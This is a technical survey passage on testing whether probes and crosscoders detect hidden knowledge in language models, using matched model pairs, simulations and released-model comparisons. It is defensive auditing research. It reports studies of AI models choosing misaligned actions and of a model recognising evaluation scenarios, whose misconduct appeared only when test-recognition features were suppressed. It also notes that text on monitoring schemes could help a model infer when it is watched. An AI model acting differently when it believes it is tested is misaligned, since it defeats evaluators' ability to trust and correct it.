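In Jayabahu's second version of the game, the prompt gave the lengths of two queues and a rule for turning the comparison into a bit. The bit depended on both which queue was longer and whether the rule used "more" or "fewer". In one Gemma model, linear probes stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, even though the prompt contained everything needed to work out the bit. An auditor who ran these probes only on early layers would have found no sign of it. A nonlinear probe might have succeeded there, but it can also learn more of the task by itself.

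A matched pair can reveal that a probe misses knowledge, but only if a separate test of behaviour confirms that the exposed model has it. For facts that the unexposed model cannot answer, the possible results are:

| Exposed model answers correctly | Probe does better in exposed model | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The probe detects the knowledge, if null pairs show no similar gap |
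| Yes | No | The knowledge is present and the probe misses it |
| No | No | Undetermined, because the model may not have learned the facts |
| No | Yes | Hidden knowledge or some other difference between the models |

Confirming which facts the exposed model learned also affects the estimate of the probe's sensitivity. In the invented example, the probe read half of all the facts. If direct questions showed that the exposed model had learned only 80 percent of them, the probe would have read 0.5/0.8, or about 63 percent, of the facts it could have found. This assumes the model had stored none of the other facts in a form it could not express.

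*Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) gives an example of the second row, though its measures use a model's outputs instead of its activations. The paper compared two ways of further training models that had already learned planted secrets. Models whose new training data included the secrets scored 1.00 on a recall test and the others scored 0.88, but one measure of average prediction error barely changed in either case. A researcher who used only that measure might have concluded that including the secrets had no effect.

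Similar behaviour is weak evidence that two models have the same knowledge. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared models that refused harmful requests about equally often but had different training histories. Concepts related to the requests were generally easier to read from the activations of models with earlier exposure to harmful material. The difference remained when they read both models in the same way instead of fitting a separate readout to each. A refusal therefore cannot confirm that an unexposed model lacks the target knowledge, so the researcher has to rely on the record of its training data.

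## Crosscoders: simulations with known answers and comparisons of released models

A researcher fitting a probe has to know which knowledge to look for and label examples of it. A crosscoder learns its features from the two models' activations without labels. The researcher then looks for features that exist in only one model. In a matched pair, some of these should correspond to the target knowledge.

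The first version of the crosscoder labelled thousands of features as exclusive to one model when most of them existed in both, and later versions can miss real differences. Researchers can count these errors in simulations, where they know the right answers, but they have had to rely on indirect checks for released models.

### Training on two models at once

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, an Anthropic note they described as preliminary. Crosscoders extend the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs one model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of two models from a single dictionary.

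Most published comparisons are between a base model and its chat version. Both models read the same text. At each token, the crosscoder calculates the strength of every feature j from the two activations together:

f_j = max(0, e_j,base · h_base + e_j,chat · h_chat + b_j)

where h is an activation, and e and b are learned weights. It then reconstructs each model's activation from the same feature strengths, using a separate direction d for each model:

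ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + c_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j d_j,chat + c_chat

where c is a learned constant. Training reduces the reconstruction errors for both models plus a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty:

loss = error_base + error_chat + μ Σ f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length of a direction and μ sets the weight of the penalty.

Both models share each feature's strength, so a difference between them has to appear in the directions. If a concept exists only in the chat model, a base direction does nothing to reduce the error, and the penalty shrinks it to zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treated a base direction of zero length as the sign of a chat-only feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expressed this as a relative norm difference:

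Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

A value of 0 means that only the base model has a direction for the feature, 0.5 means that the two models' directions are equally long, and 1 means that only the chat model has one. Minder and colleagues labelled a feature "chat-only" if its value was at least 0.9, so its base direction could still be up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

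### Features that only seem to be missing

A concept that the base model lacks will have a base direction of zero length, but a concept that the base model has can also end up with one. Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty produces these false alarms.

The first is complete shrinkage, which happens when a concept is present in both models but weaker in one. Suppose a feature has strength 1, the concept contributes 1.0 to the chat activation and 0.15 to the base activation, and μ is 0.2. If the error is half the squared gap, leaving the concept out of the base reconstruction adds about 0.011 to the loss. Including it in full adds a penalty of 0.03, and including only part of it also gives a higher loss than leaving it out. Training therefore sets the base direction to zero, and the feature looks exclusive to the chat model.

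The second is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a dictionary feature). Suppose both models represent a concept with a direction of length 1, and its strength on some token is 2. One shared feature has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active together have a total penalty of 2 × (0 + 1) + 2 × (1 + 0) = 4. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss is the same for the correct description (one shared feature) and the misleading one (two model-specific features).

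To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It asks how large a multiple of a feature's chat direction would best account for some target y, which can come from either model. By least squares, that multiple is

β = Σ f(x_i) (d_chat · y_i) / (‖d_chat‖² Σ f(x_i)²)

where the sums run over all tokens x_i. The ratio ν = β_base/β_chat compares the two models. It should be near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for a shared one.

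They calculated ν with two targets. To detect complete shrinkage, they used the part of each activation that the rest of the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If the feature accounts for some of this remainder in the base model, the penalty has suppressed a real base direction. To detect latent decoupling, they used the reconstructions, where a high ratio means that other features represent the concept in the base model. They counted a feature as truly chat-specific if the first ratio was below 0.2 and the second below 0.5.

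### How many features failed in Gemma

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and chat logs. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the check. It also learned 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, that pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60 percent of these pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the models had the same concept but used it on different occasions, and that an auditor would be wrong to read such a chat-only feature as new knowledge.

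The remedy was to replace the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active. A BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, an average of 100 per token in this experiment, and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a useful base direction towards zero. The limit also discourages splitting a shared concept into two features, because that would use two of the 100 places.

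| Crosscoder | Base-only features | Shared features | Chat-only features |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 1,437 | 53,569 | 3,176 |
| BatchTopK | 5 | 62,373 | 134 |

Most of the 134 passed the check, but a cutoff of 0.9 is too strict for this design. Minder and colleagues also took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norm difference. At every threshold they chose for ν, more of these features passed than of the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder. Many real chat features therefore had base directions too long to count as "chat-only". The problems with the L1 penalty also appeared in two Llama models and in a crosscoder that other researchers had trained on Gemma.

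A test of the features' effects gave results consistent with latent scaling. Minder and colleagues added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's. Over the first few tokens of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative norm difference closed 50 percent of the gap, while the other half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by this difference did not show which ones mattered.

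Even after this check, it is unclear what a chat-specific feature represents. Minder and colleagues could not tell whether such a feature was a new concept or an old one that chat training had made active in new contexts. Also, 40 percent of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that divide a conversation into turns, so much of the difference between the models concerned the chat format. Builders of a matched pair can avoid this format difference by giving both models the same chat training.

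### The bias towards shared features

BatchTopK makes the opposite error more likely. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it gets a place in the dictionary ahead of a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. A difference between the models therefore has to be unusually important to be included.

Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the active features separately for each model. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only features, but the extra ones tended to result from latent decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific features did not rise.

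The exclusive features that a crosscoder does learn may also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to be active on a large share of tokens and to respond to several unrelated things. To address this, they reserved part of the dictionary for shared features, which have the same direction in both models and a weaker sparsity penalty. The shared features capture much of what the models have in common, leaving the rest of the dictionary free for differences.

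Jiralerspong and Bricken went further with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary into three parts before training. One part can read and reconstruct only model A's activations, another only model B's, and the third serves both. In the loss

‖h_A − ĥ_A(A-only and shared features)‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B(B-only and shared features)‖²

an A-only feature gains nothing from being useful to model B, so shared features can no longer crowd it out. Its direction in model B is exactly zero by design.

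### A simulation with 102 known differences

To compare the designs, Jiralerspong and Bricken built a simulation with 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. The two simulated models shared 1,946 concepts, and each had another 51 of its own. For each data point, the researchers added up the directions of a small random selection of concepts to make an activation. They randomly transformed model A's directions to produce model B's, imitating two models with different internal coordinates.

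They trained each design on 800 million pairs of activations and repeated the experiment with five seeds. A feature counted as recovering a concept if the cosine similarity between their directions was above 0.8. In 256 dimensions, a random direction would practically never be that similar to a concept's direction.

| Design | Exclusive concepts recovered | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard crosscoder | Fewer than the DFC | Usually fewer than the DFC |
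| Designated shared features | Fewer than the DFC | Usually fewer than the DFC |
| DFC | Most | Usually most |

The DFC's advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably normal for real language models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, though the delay was shorter for the DFC. A researcher who stops training early to save compute will therefore miss exclusive features first.

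Some of the false positives were shared concepts labelled as exclusive, and others were features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that extra false positives are acceptable in a safety audit, because an auditor can check doubtful features but not ones the crosscoder missed. That is reasonable if the crosscoder is only a first screen, but false positives are a problem if the auditor wants to treat an exclusive feature as evidence that one model has the knowledge.

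Their false-positive rate is the share of features labelled exclusive that represent shared concepts, not the share of shared concepts that the crosscoder wrongly flags. The two can differ greatly when real differences are rare. Suppose, with invented rates, that a crosscoder flags 80 percent of the 102 exclusive concepts and only 5 percent of the 1,946 shared ones. It then flags about 82 concepts correctly and 97 wrongly, so more than half of its findings are false. The proportion of false findings would be higher still for a well-matched pair, whose models differ much less than the simulated ones.

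The simulation is also easier than a real comparison in one respect, because every shared concept in model A has an exact counterpart in model B under a single transformation. Two real models may represent the same fact in ways that no such transformation connects, and a crosscoder could then label the fact as exclusive to each model.

### Llama and Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken next compared two released models from different developers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The two models split text into tokens differently. "1989" may be a single token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in the other. So they matched stretches of text that covered the same characters and used the activation at the last token of each. They trained a standard crosscoder and a DFC on 100 million matched pairs of activations. Each crosscoder had 131,072 features, and the DFC reserved 5 percent of its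 features for each model.

First they checked that the DFC had aligned the two models. They took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user, found by a separate method, and translated it through the shared features. Adding the translated direction to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user too. This is a positive control for the shared part of the dictionary, but it doesn't test the exclusive parts.

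Nobody has a list of the true differences between Llama and Qwen, so the researchers could not count correct and incorrect features as they had in the simulation. Latent scaling was not available either. It looks for the chat model's direction in the base model's activations, which makes sense only if the two models share coordinates. They devised an exclusivity score instead:

1. Fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder.
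2. Translate a feature's direction through this map.
3. Add the original direction to its own model and the translated one to the other model, at several strengths, while both respond to open prompts such as "Tell me something".
4. Have a language model rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the feature's effect did not transfer, and a score of 1 means it transferred almost perfectly. The researchers sampled 500 features from each category and kept those that were active, had a clear description and visibly changed the model's output. Most of the DFC's exclusive features scored at or near 5. For the standard crosscoder, the researchers used the 500 features with the most one-sided directions for each model, and many of these scored 1. Shared features from the two crosscoders had almost identical scores.

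The usual measures of crosscoder quality did not show this difference. Both versions explained 81.7 percent of the variance in the activations, and their features were equally easy to describe. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a crosscoder can find the differences between two models.

Some of the DFC's features corresponded to real differences in behaviour. One Qwen feature controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and a Llama feature controlled claims of American superiority. Steering either feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other. But most of the features labelled exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screen.

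The results also varied between training runs of the crosscoder. In five runs with different seeds or partition sizes, the Communist Party feature appeared all five times and the American feature four times. Narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three runs. A single run could miss a feature that another run on the same two models finds, so an estimate of sensitivity has to average over several crosscoders as well as several pairs of models.

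The exclusivity score has a serious weakness as a measure of knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, a Llama feature made Llama talk about floating islands, but the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The feature therefore received the maximum score of 5, although Qwen presumably knows what a floating island is. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that exclusivity applies to how a model represents a concept, not to whether it has the concept. A poor linear map would also raise the score.

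The score is probably unsuitable for single facts. A feature for one invented person's birthday would have little visible effect on an answer to "Tell me something", and the researchers' filter would remove it before scoring.

### Using matched pairs to count the errors

A matched pair would supply part of the missing list of differences. If the exposed model learned 500 planted facts, a researcher can measure the crosscoder's recall, or sensitivity, as the fraction of those facts that its exclusive features reveal. Repeating this for facts planted at different doses would give a detection limit.

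The researcher first has to define a hit. In the simulation, a feature was correct if it pointed in the same direction as a known concept, but nobody knows in advance which direction a language model will use for a planted fact. A feature can reasonably count as a hit if it is more active on the planted texts than on comparable texts with zero copies, and if removing it from the exposed model's activations makes the model worse at answering questions about the planted facts. The second condition guards against features that respond to the facts' subject or style without helping the model recall them.

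The crosscoder's training text also matters, because its dictionary can contain a feature for an invented person only if that person appears in the text. Ordinary web pages will not mention the invented people, even in a sample of 100 million tokens. The researcher therefore has to add the planted passages, along with an equal number of zero-copy passages so that the crosscoder's own training does not favour one group. Even then, the crosscoder may learn a single feature for the whole set of biographies. That would show that the exposed model is familiar with the template, but not that it knows any particular birthday.

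Null pairs measure the false alarms. Two models with different seeds may represent many things differently, and a crosscoder may be right to label some of those features exclusive to one model. Such features are false alarms only when used as evidence about knowledge. Gemma's 134 chat-only features show why this baseline is needed. There is no way to know how many such features any further training would produce without training crosscoders on Gemma and a copy that was trained further on ordinary text.

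The number of exclusive features in a DFC doesn't measure how much two models differ, because the researcher sets it in advance. A DFC with 5 percent partitions assigns about 6,554 exclusive features to each model even if the two models are identical. Training will also put most of these features to use, because an exclusive feature can always reduce its own model's reconstruction error, the loss doesn't depend on whether the other model has the same concept, and an extra loss term reactivates inactive features. Two identical models would probably end up with near copies of the same features in both partitions.

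Something like this may already happen with closely related models. In preliminary tests on base models and their finetuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered what earlier researchers call "mirror features" and found that their method can perform poorly in this setting. They did not investigate why. Finetuned pairs are the easiest matched pairs to make, so the limitation is considerable.

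The researcher should therefore calibrate a score for each feature instead of a count. One possible score is how much more active the feature is on planted texts than on zero-copy texts. The researcher would set the threshold using the highest scores in crosscoders trained on null pairs, as in any search over many features. In a finetuned pair, the researcher could first use latent scaling to remove features that also exist in the original model.

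Crosscoders should be most useful for pairs of models that were trained separately, such as the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models, because plain subtraction is unreliable for such pairs. The PolyPythias runs could supply null pairs, though those models are smaller and were trained on a different corpus.

Crosscoders can also compare stages of one training run. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) trained them on snapshots of a model to follow how features emerge and change during pretraining. Hubble's intermediate checkpoints would allow a similar study of planted text. For example, in the model that received its insertions only in the last quarter of training, a feature for the planted biographies should have a direction of almost zero length before the insertions began and of substantial length afterwards. The standard model's checkpoints would show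 which features appear at that stage without the insertions.

### A version for narrow finetuning

A planted fact may change activations only slightly, so the bias towards shared features is particularly harmful in a finetuned pair. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes how the limited number of active places goes to shared features again and again, while training rarely selects the features specific to finetuning. It changes the standard design in three ways:

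- It reserves a fixed part of the dictionary for what the two models share.
- It adds a term to the loss for reconstructing the activation difference, and only the features outside the shared part can contribute to this term.
- It trains on contrasting pairs of texts to bring out differences between the models.

The paper tests the design on models finetuned to have known properties, and steers them with the resulting features. It reports that the method reliably captures small changes in the activations that have a large effect on behaviour.

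That tests sensitivity on something close to planted pairs. An auditor also needs the false-positive rate to interpret a positive result on an unfamiliar model. Like the DFC, this design sets aside features for differences, so it could describe some difference in a pair where nothing relevant has changed. A term that rewards reconstructing the difference may also pick up the general trace of narrow finetuning before any particular fact. The most informative control would be a partner model finetuned on a different subject.

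### Cost and yield compared with activation differences

A researcher can also study the difference between two models' activations directly. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the chat activation minus the base activation and compared it with a BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B. They measured how much of the gap between the two models' predictions each method could close.

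| Method | Gap closed by the reconstruction | Gap closed by what the reconstruction missed |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Autoencoder on differences | 88% | 30% |

The crosscoder's reconstruction error thus mattered as much for behaviour as its reconstruction. A version of the autoencoder with only 2,304 features still closed 82 percent of the gap, so the autoencoder's advantage did not come from having more features. Dumas and colleagues concluded that it is unclear whether crosscoders should be the default method. They planned to compare such methods on models with known changes, including facts planted with synthetic documents, because it is hard to tell which method is better without a known right answer.

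The comparison does not show which method is better at finding facts. Chat training changes a model's predictions on nearly every response, while a planted birthday changes them on only a few tokens, so a method could close 88 percent of the average gap without detecting the birthday.

The Activation Difference Lens is simpler still, because it averages the differences instead of training a dictionary. It used only 50,000 token positions, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on 2,000 times as many. However, a crosscoder describes each feature separately, along with the contexts in which it is active. An average can reveal that the finetuning was about baking, but it mixes together everything else that changed.

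Minder and colleagues estimate that comparing a pair of models the size of Gemma 2 2B takes about 32 GPU hours: 16 to collect activations from both models, 10 to train the crosscoder and 6 for latent scaling. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about 96 GPU hours for their larger models, plus about 500,000 queries to a commercial language model to describe the features.

These amounts are modest for a single comparison, but the 60 null pairs needed to bound the false-positive rate at about 5 percent would take roughly 1,900 GPU hours at the smaller size and 5,800 at the larger, not including model training. Very small models would need much less compute. In one informal experiment with a 33-million-parameter model, all the training and analysis took under an hour on a consumer graphics card, though error rates measured at that size might not hold for larger models.

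For a finetuned pair, it therefore makes sense to start with activation differences and train a crosscoder only if those differences don't show what has changed. The effort of training a crosscoder is easier to justify for models pretrained separately.

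## Pairs for broad concepts such as AI, people and deception

All the pairs described so far differ in knowledge their builders could list, such as an invented birthday, a secret word or the contents of a set of virology papers. Auditors also want to know what a model understands about broader subjects, such as people, deception, or AI systems and how people test them. Nobody can build a clean pair for these subjects because so much human text discusses them. The closest experiments vary how much text about a concept a model trains on, or compare two models that both have the concept.

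### Why a broad concept is hard to withhold

Few documents explain what deception is, but many rely on the concept. A court report about a forged will, the rules of poker, a bank's advice on passwords and most novels teach a model something about deception without using the word.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent of documents discuss deception openly and another 50 percent imply it. If builders remove only the 1 percent, the model can still learn the concept from the documents that imply it. If they remove both groups, they lose about half the corpus, and the rest is mostly text such as manuals, tables and recipes. A model trained on that text would also lack much of history, law and ordinary conversation, so it would be little better as a negative control than a network with random weights.

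O'Brien and colleagues removed about a twelfth of their documents to withhold just one area of biology, and a model can reconstruct a broad concept from far more text.

AI is probably the easiest of the three to withhold from the pretraining data, because much of the writing about it is recent and has its own vocabulary. Nobody seems to have published a pretraining run that withholds text about people or deception.

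### Varying the amount of text about AI

In 2025, after *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien described a plan to measure how much discussion of AI safety popular pretraining datasets contain, then train models without that discussion and see how their behaviour changes. He and his co-authors carried out a version of this plan in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), to find out whether training a model on text about misaligned AI systems, which act against their developers' intentions, makes it behave that way too.

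Their models match those in *Deep Ignorance* in size and in the length of both training phases, and the researchers trained the unfiltered baseline further from that project's checkpoint. For the filtered model, they removed the documents that a blocklist flagged, 9.30 percent in the first phase and 7.88 percent in the second, and repeated documents they had kept to fill the gap. For other models, they left the data unfiltered and added synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which an AI takes either the misaligned or the aligned action in a high-stakes situation.

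They tested each model on 4,174 questions that describe a situation and offer two actions. The synthetic documents covered the situations in questions drawn from articles but not in those drawn from a textbook. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any chat training, where guessing would give 50 percent.

| Training data | Synthetic tokens | Article questions | Textbook questions |
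|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtered | None | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 67.9% |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Text about AI clearly affects what these models choose, but it is much less clear that the filtered model can serve as an unexposed one. Tice and colleagues meant to preserve basic knowledge of AI, so a document that mentions a robot stays in the corpus unless it also contains a negative term such as "kills" or a term that triggers removal by itself. They designed the blocklist to catch all 230 documents about misaligned AI or similar conflicts in a labelled set, so its success on that set does not show how much it missed elsewhere. The blocklist also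 removed too much. The word "transformer" alone was enough to flag a document, so the filter probably removed articles about electrical equipment.

The questions measure behaviour instead of knowledge. The filtered model chose the misaligned action less often than chance, but a model with no knowledge of AI could do the same by drawing on training text about decent people. A researcher who wanted to use the filtered model as a negative control would first have to test its knowledge of AI directly.

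The runs are also imperfectly matched. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one seed per condition, and the models with synthetic text added throughout trained on their data in a different order. After identical chat training, the model given aligned examples throughout averaged 0.45 on seven general benchmarks, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered model. Without more seeds, nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from the added text.

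Chat training added more than two million conversations to every model's data, and some of them probably mention AI, so the models from before that stage are better suited to calibration. Chat training also disrupted the relation between dose and behaviour. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given misaligned examples throughout chose the misaligned action 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.5 percent for the unfiltered model.

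The best-matched pair in the release is probably the two models that received synthetic text only at the end. Training for each continued from the finished baseline for a billion tokens, half of them repeated from earlier training and half synthetic. The two models therefore saw about the same amount of text about AI in similar situations, and the main difference is how the AI behaved in it. A test that distinguishes them is unlikely to be detecting mere familiarity with AI, though it may be detecting the strong trace that concentrated late training leaves. Tice and colleagues suggest using their models for probing and for comparing internals.

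### Models trained on text from before a date

Builders can avoid searching a modern corpus for every mention of a concept by training only on text written before the concept existed. This cannot work for people or deception, which appear in the writing of every period. It works only partly for AI, since the word "robot" comes from a 1920 play about artificial workers who rebel.

The closest thing to a matched pair of this kind is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, and its "modern twin". The twin has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computation. Its training data was 260 billion tokens of modern web text, according to talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base* model card. Talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests. According to *Introducing talkie*, leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the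 gap on knowledge tests. Talkie's developers suspect that errors in the scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain the rest. A probe that separates the two models could therefore be responding to scanning errors rather than to a difference in knowledge.

Talkie also contains information from after its cutoff. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, note that it correctly identified who was US president in 1936. For their own model, which stops at 1913, they removed library stamps, catalogue entries and web addresses that people had later added to old books, but they still consider complete removal difficult.

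Errors in dating books can badly undermine a cutoff, as happened with a Classical Chinese model. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) first dated books by the earliest dynasty name in their opening lines. This method matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus, meant to stop at 1840, contained scattered modern material but very little else from after 1644. When asked to continue a list of emperors' reign names that ended with the one current in 1840, the model gave the next name, which came after the cutoff.

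Liu re-dated the books, cleaned them and trained a new model. An audit then checked the corpus for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had ignored. It found at least four late books and, in a medical classic, 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924. None of Liu's tests on the model revealed this contamination. Without the corpus audit, an auditor might have taken those test results as evidence that the corpus contained no text from after the cutoff.

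Liu also trained smaller models that differed only in corpus, which makes them better matched than talkie and its twin. Liu measured how much worse each model predicted accounts of events after 1840 than accounts of events up to 1820, relative to a modern model, as a ratio where 1 means no difference. Adding later court records to the training data lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models' results diverged from the 1820s onward, when the added records begin. The test evidently responds to a known change in the data, although it did not detect the scattered contamination.

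Models with yearly cutoffs also make closely matched pairs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists TiMaGPT, twelve small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, and ChronoGPT, with a checkpoint for every year from 1999 to 2024. Models from neighbouring years share most of their training text, but the later model's text also covers new elections, films and wars, along with anything new about AI. Researchers could estimate the effect of this other material by comparing models from neighbouring years when writing about AI changed little.

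### Two checkpoints that both have the concept

Developers of large commercial models usually cannot retrain one without a concept, but they have its earlier checkpoints. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) compares the finished model with an early checkpoint from post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic's researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on a checkpoint from that stage and confirmed that it reconstructed other checkpoints about equally well. They then ranked its features by how much their average activation had changed on several sets of prompts.

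Some of the features that grew most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct were those for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and writing about AI safety. On one set of scenarios, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the growth there could not come from the model's remarks about being tested. Ordinary pretraining documents produced little change, while random chat questions produced large changes, but mainly in features for the chat format. These comparison texts serve much the same purpose as untouched facts in a difference-in-differences design.

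The researchers also suppressed features and other directions related to recognising tests in 100 of the scenarios. Without this change, over 80 percent of the model's responses included a statement that it was being tested, and none showed misconduct. Suppressing some of the directions raised the rate of misconduct to as much as 8 or 9 percent. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength produced no misconduct, so the effect was not simply damage from altering the activations.

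This is good evidence that signs of test recognition grew during post-training and that they affect behaviour. But it doesn't provide a false-positive rate, because neither checkpoint is known to lack the ability to recognise tests. Anthropic suspects that the model could already do so near the start of post-training and that this recognition only became more prominent later. Some of the growth might also come from the model's familiarity with the scenarios, which closely resembled ones used in training.

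The same analysis found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed. Anthropic cautions that this does not rule out deception. A ranking by change cannot reveal a feature that is equally active in both checkpoints, because the difference is zero whether its average activation stays at 0.4 or stays at zero. The analysis also had no positive control. To supply one, researchers could train a copy of the early checkpoint to deceive in some known way, confirm from its behaviour that it does, and check whether the relevant features rank highly.

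An unexposed model may become harder to find. Anthropic later reported that tests and real use appear to be largely distinguishable in Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Carrying a detection limit from a fact to a concept

Nobody can measure a detection limit for deception directly. An auditor might instead use a limit measured on planted facts, but it may not apply to deception. A probe that reliably finds facts that appeared 64 times in a model's training data could still miss a concept that appeared millions of times.

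Tice and colleagues replaced about 46.5 billion tokens of flagged web text, nearly two million times the roughly 25,000 tokens that a typical *Hubble* passage adds when inserted 256 times in a corpus of the same size. Even if only one in a hundred of the flagged tokens concerned AI, the ratio would be more than 18,000. No detection curve from planted text covers amounts that large. Still, if the amount of text were all that mattered, the borrowed limit would be cautious.

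But a planted fact usually appears in a few forms, while a concept is spread over many contexts that a model may not connect. Suppose 64 documents state a fact in eight contexts, with eight documents for each. If the model learns one connected fact, the invented detection curve used earlier for *Hubble* gives a sensitivity of 88 percent. If it learns eight unconnected versions and the probe detects only one, the effective dose is eight copies and the sensitivity is about 36 percent. Similarly, a probe fitted on examples of fraud might miss a bluff at cards, even if the model's training data contained many examples of both.

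The effect of training text also depends on when it is added. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding half a billion tokens about misaligned AI at the end of training raised misaligned choices on the article questions by 29 points, while spreading 11 times as much text over the whole run raised them by 6. A limit measured on facts planted late may therefore be too low for deception, which models learn about throughout training.

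Model size can shift the limit in the other direction, as it did in *Hubble*, but two sizes are too few to predict the limit for a model many times larger.

With a planted fact, the auditor wants to know whether the model has stored it. Hardly anyone doubts that a large model knows what deception is, so in practice the auditor wants to know whether the model is deceiving someone now. The negative control for that test can be a prompt instead of a model. Anthropic obtained one of its directions by taking the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracting those for the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". Such pairs of prompts are easy to write, but a probe can tell them apart by their wording alone, and a detection limit for stored facts does not show how well a probe would recognise deception in progress.

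### The case for using narrow controls anyway

A narrow control is most informative when the test fails on it. Suppose a model correctly answers direct questions about a planted fact in many phrasings, but a probe meant to find hidden knowledge misses that fact. An auditor can then no longer argue that the probe would have found anything the model knew. Anyone who still relies on the probe's empty result for deception has to explain why it should work better there. The much larger amount of training text about deception might be a reason, but that would need its own evidence.

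A pass doesn't show how the probe would handle a concept spread across many contexts. But many of auditors' concerns about broad concepts are fairly narrow. Tice and colleagues point out that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help it infer when someone is watching. Builders can make a matched pair for knowledge of one particular monitoring scheme, because that knowledge is factual. They could invent a scheme, describe it in papers, forum posts and news reports, and add those documents to only one model's training data. Both models would still know about AI and monitoring in general.

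Builders could then widen the target step by step, from one rule of the invented scheme to the whole scheme, and then to an invented field of research with dozens of schemes. If they kept the total dose fixed and the detection limit rose at each step, they would have measured how much sensitivity the test loses as the target broadens. If the limit stayed level, they would have better grounds for applying it to a target slightly broader than the last one, though still much narrower than people or deception.
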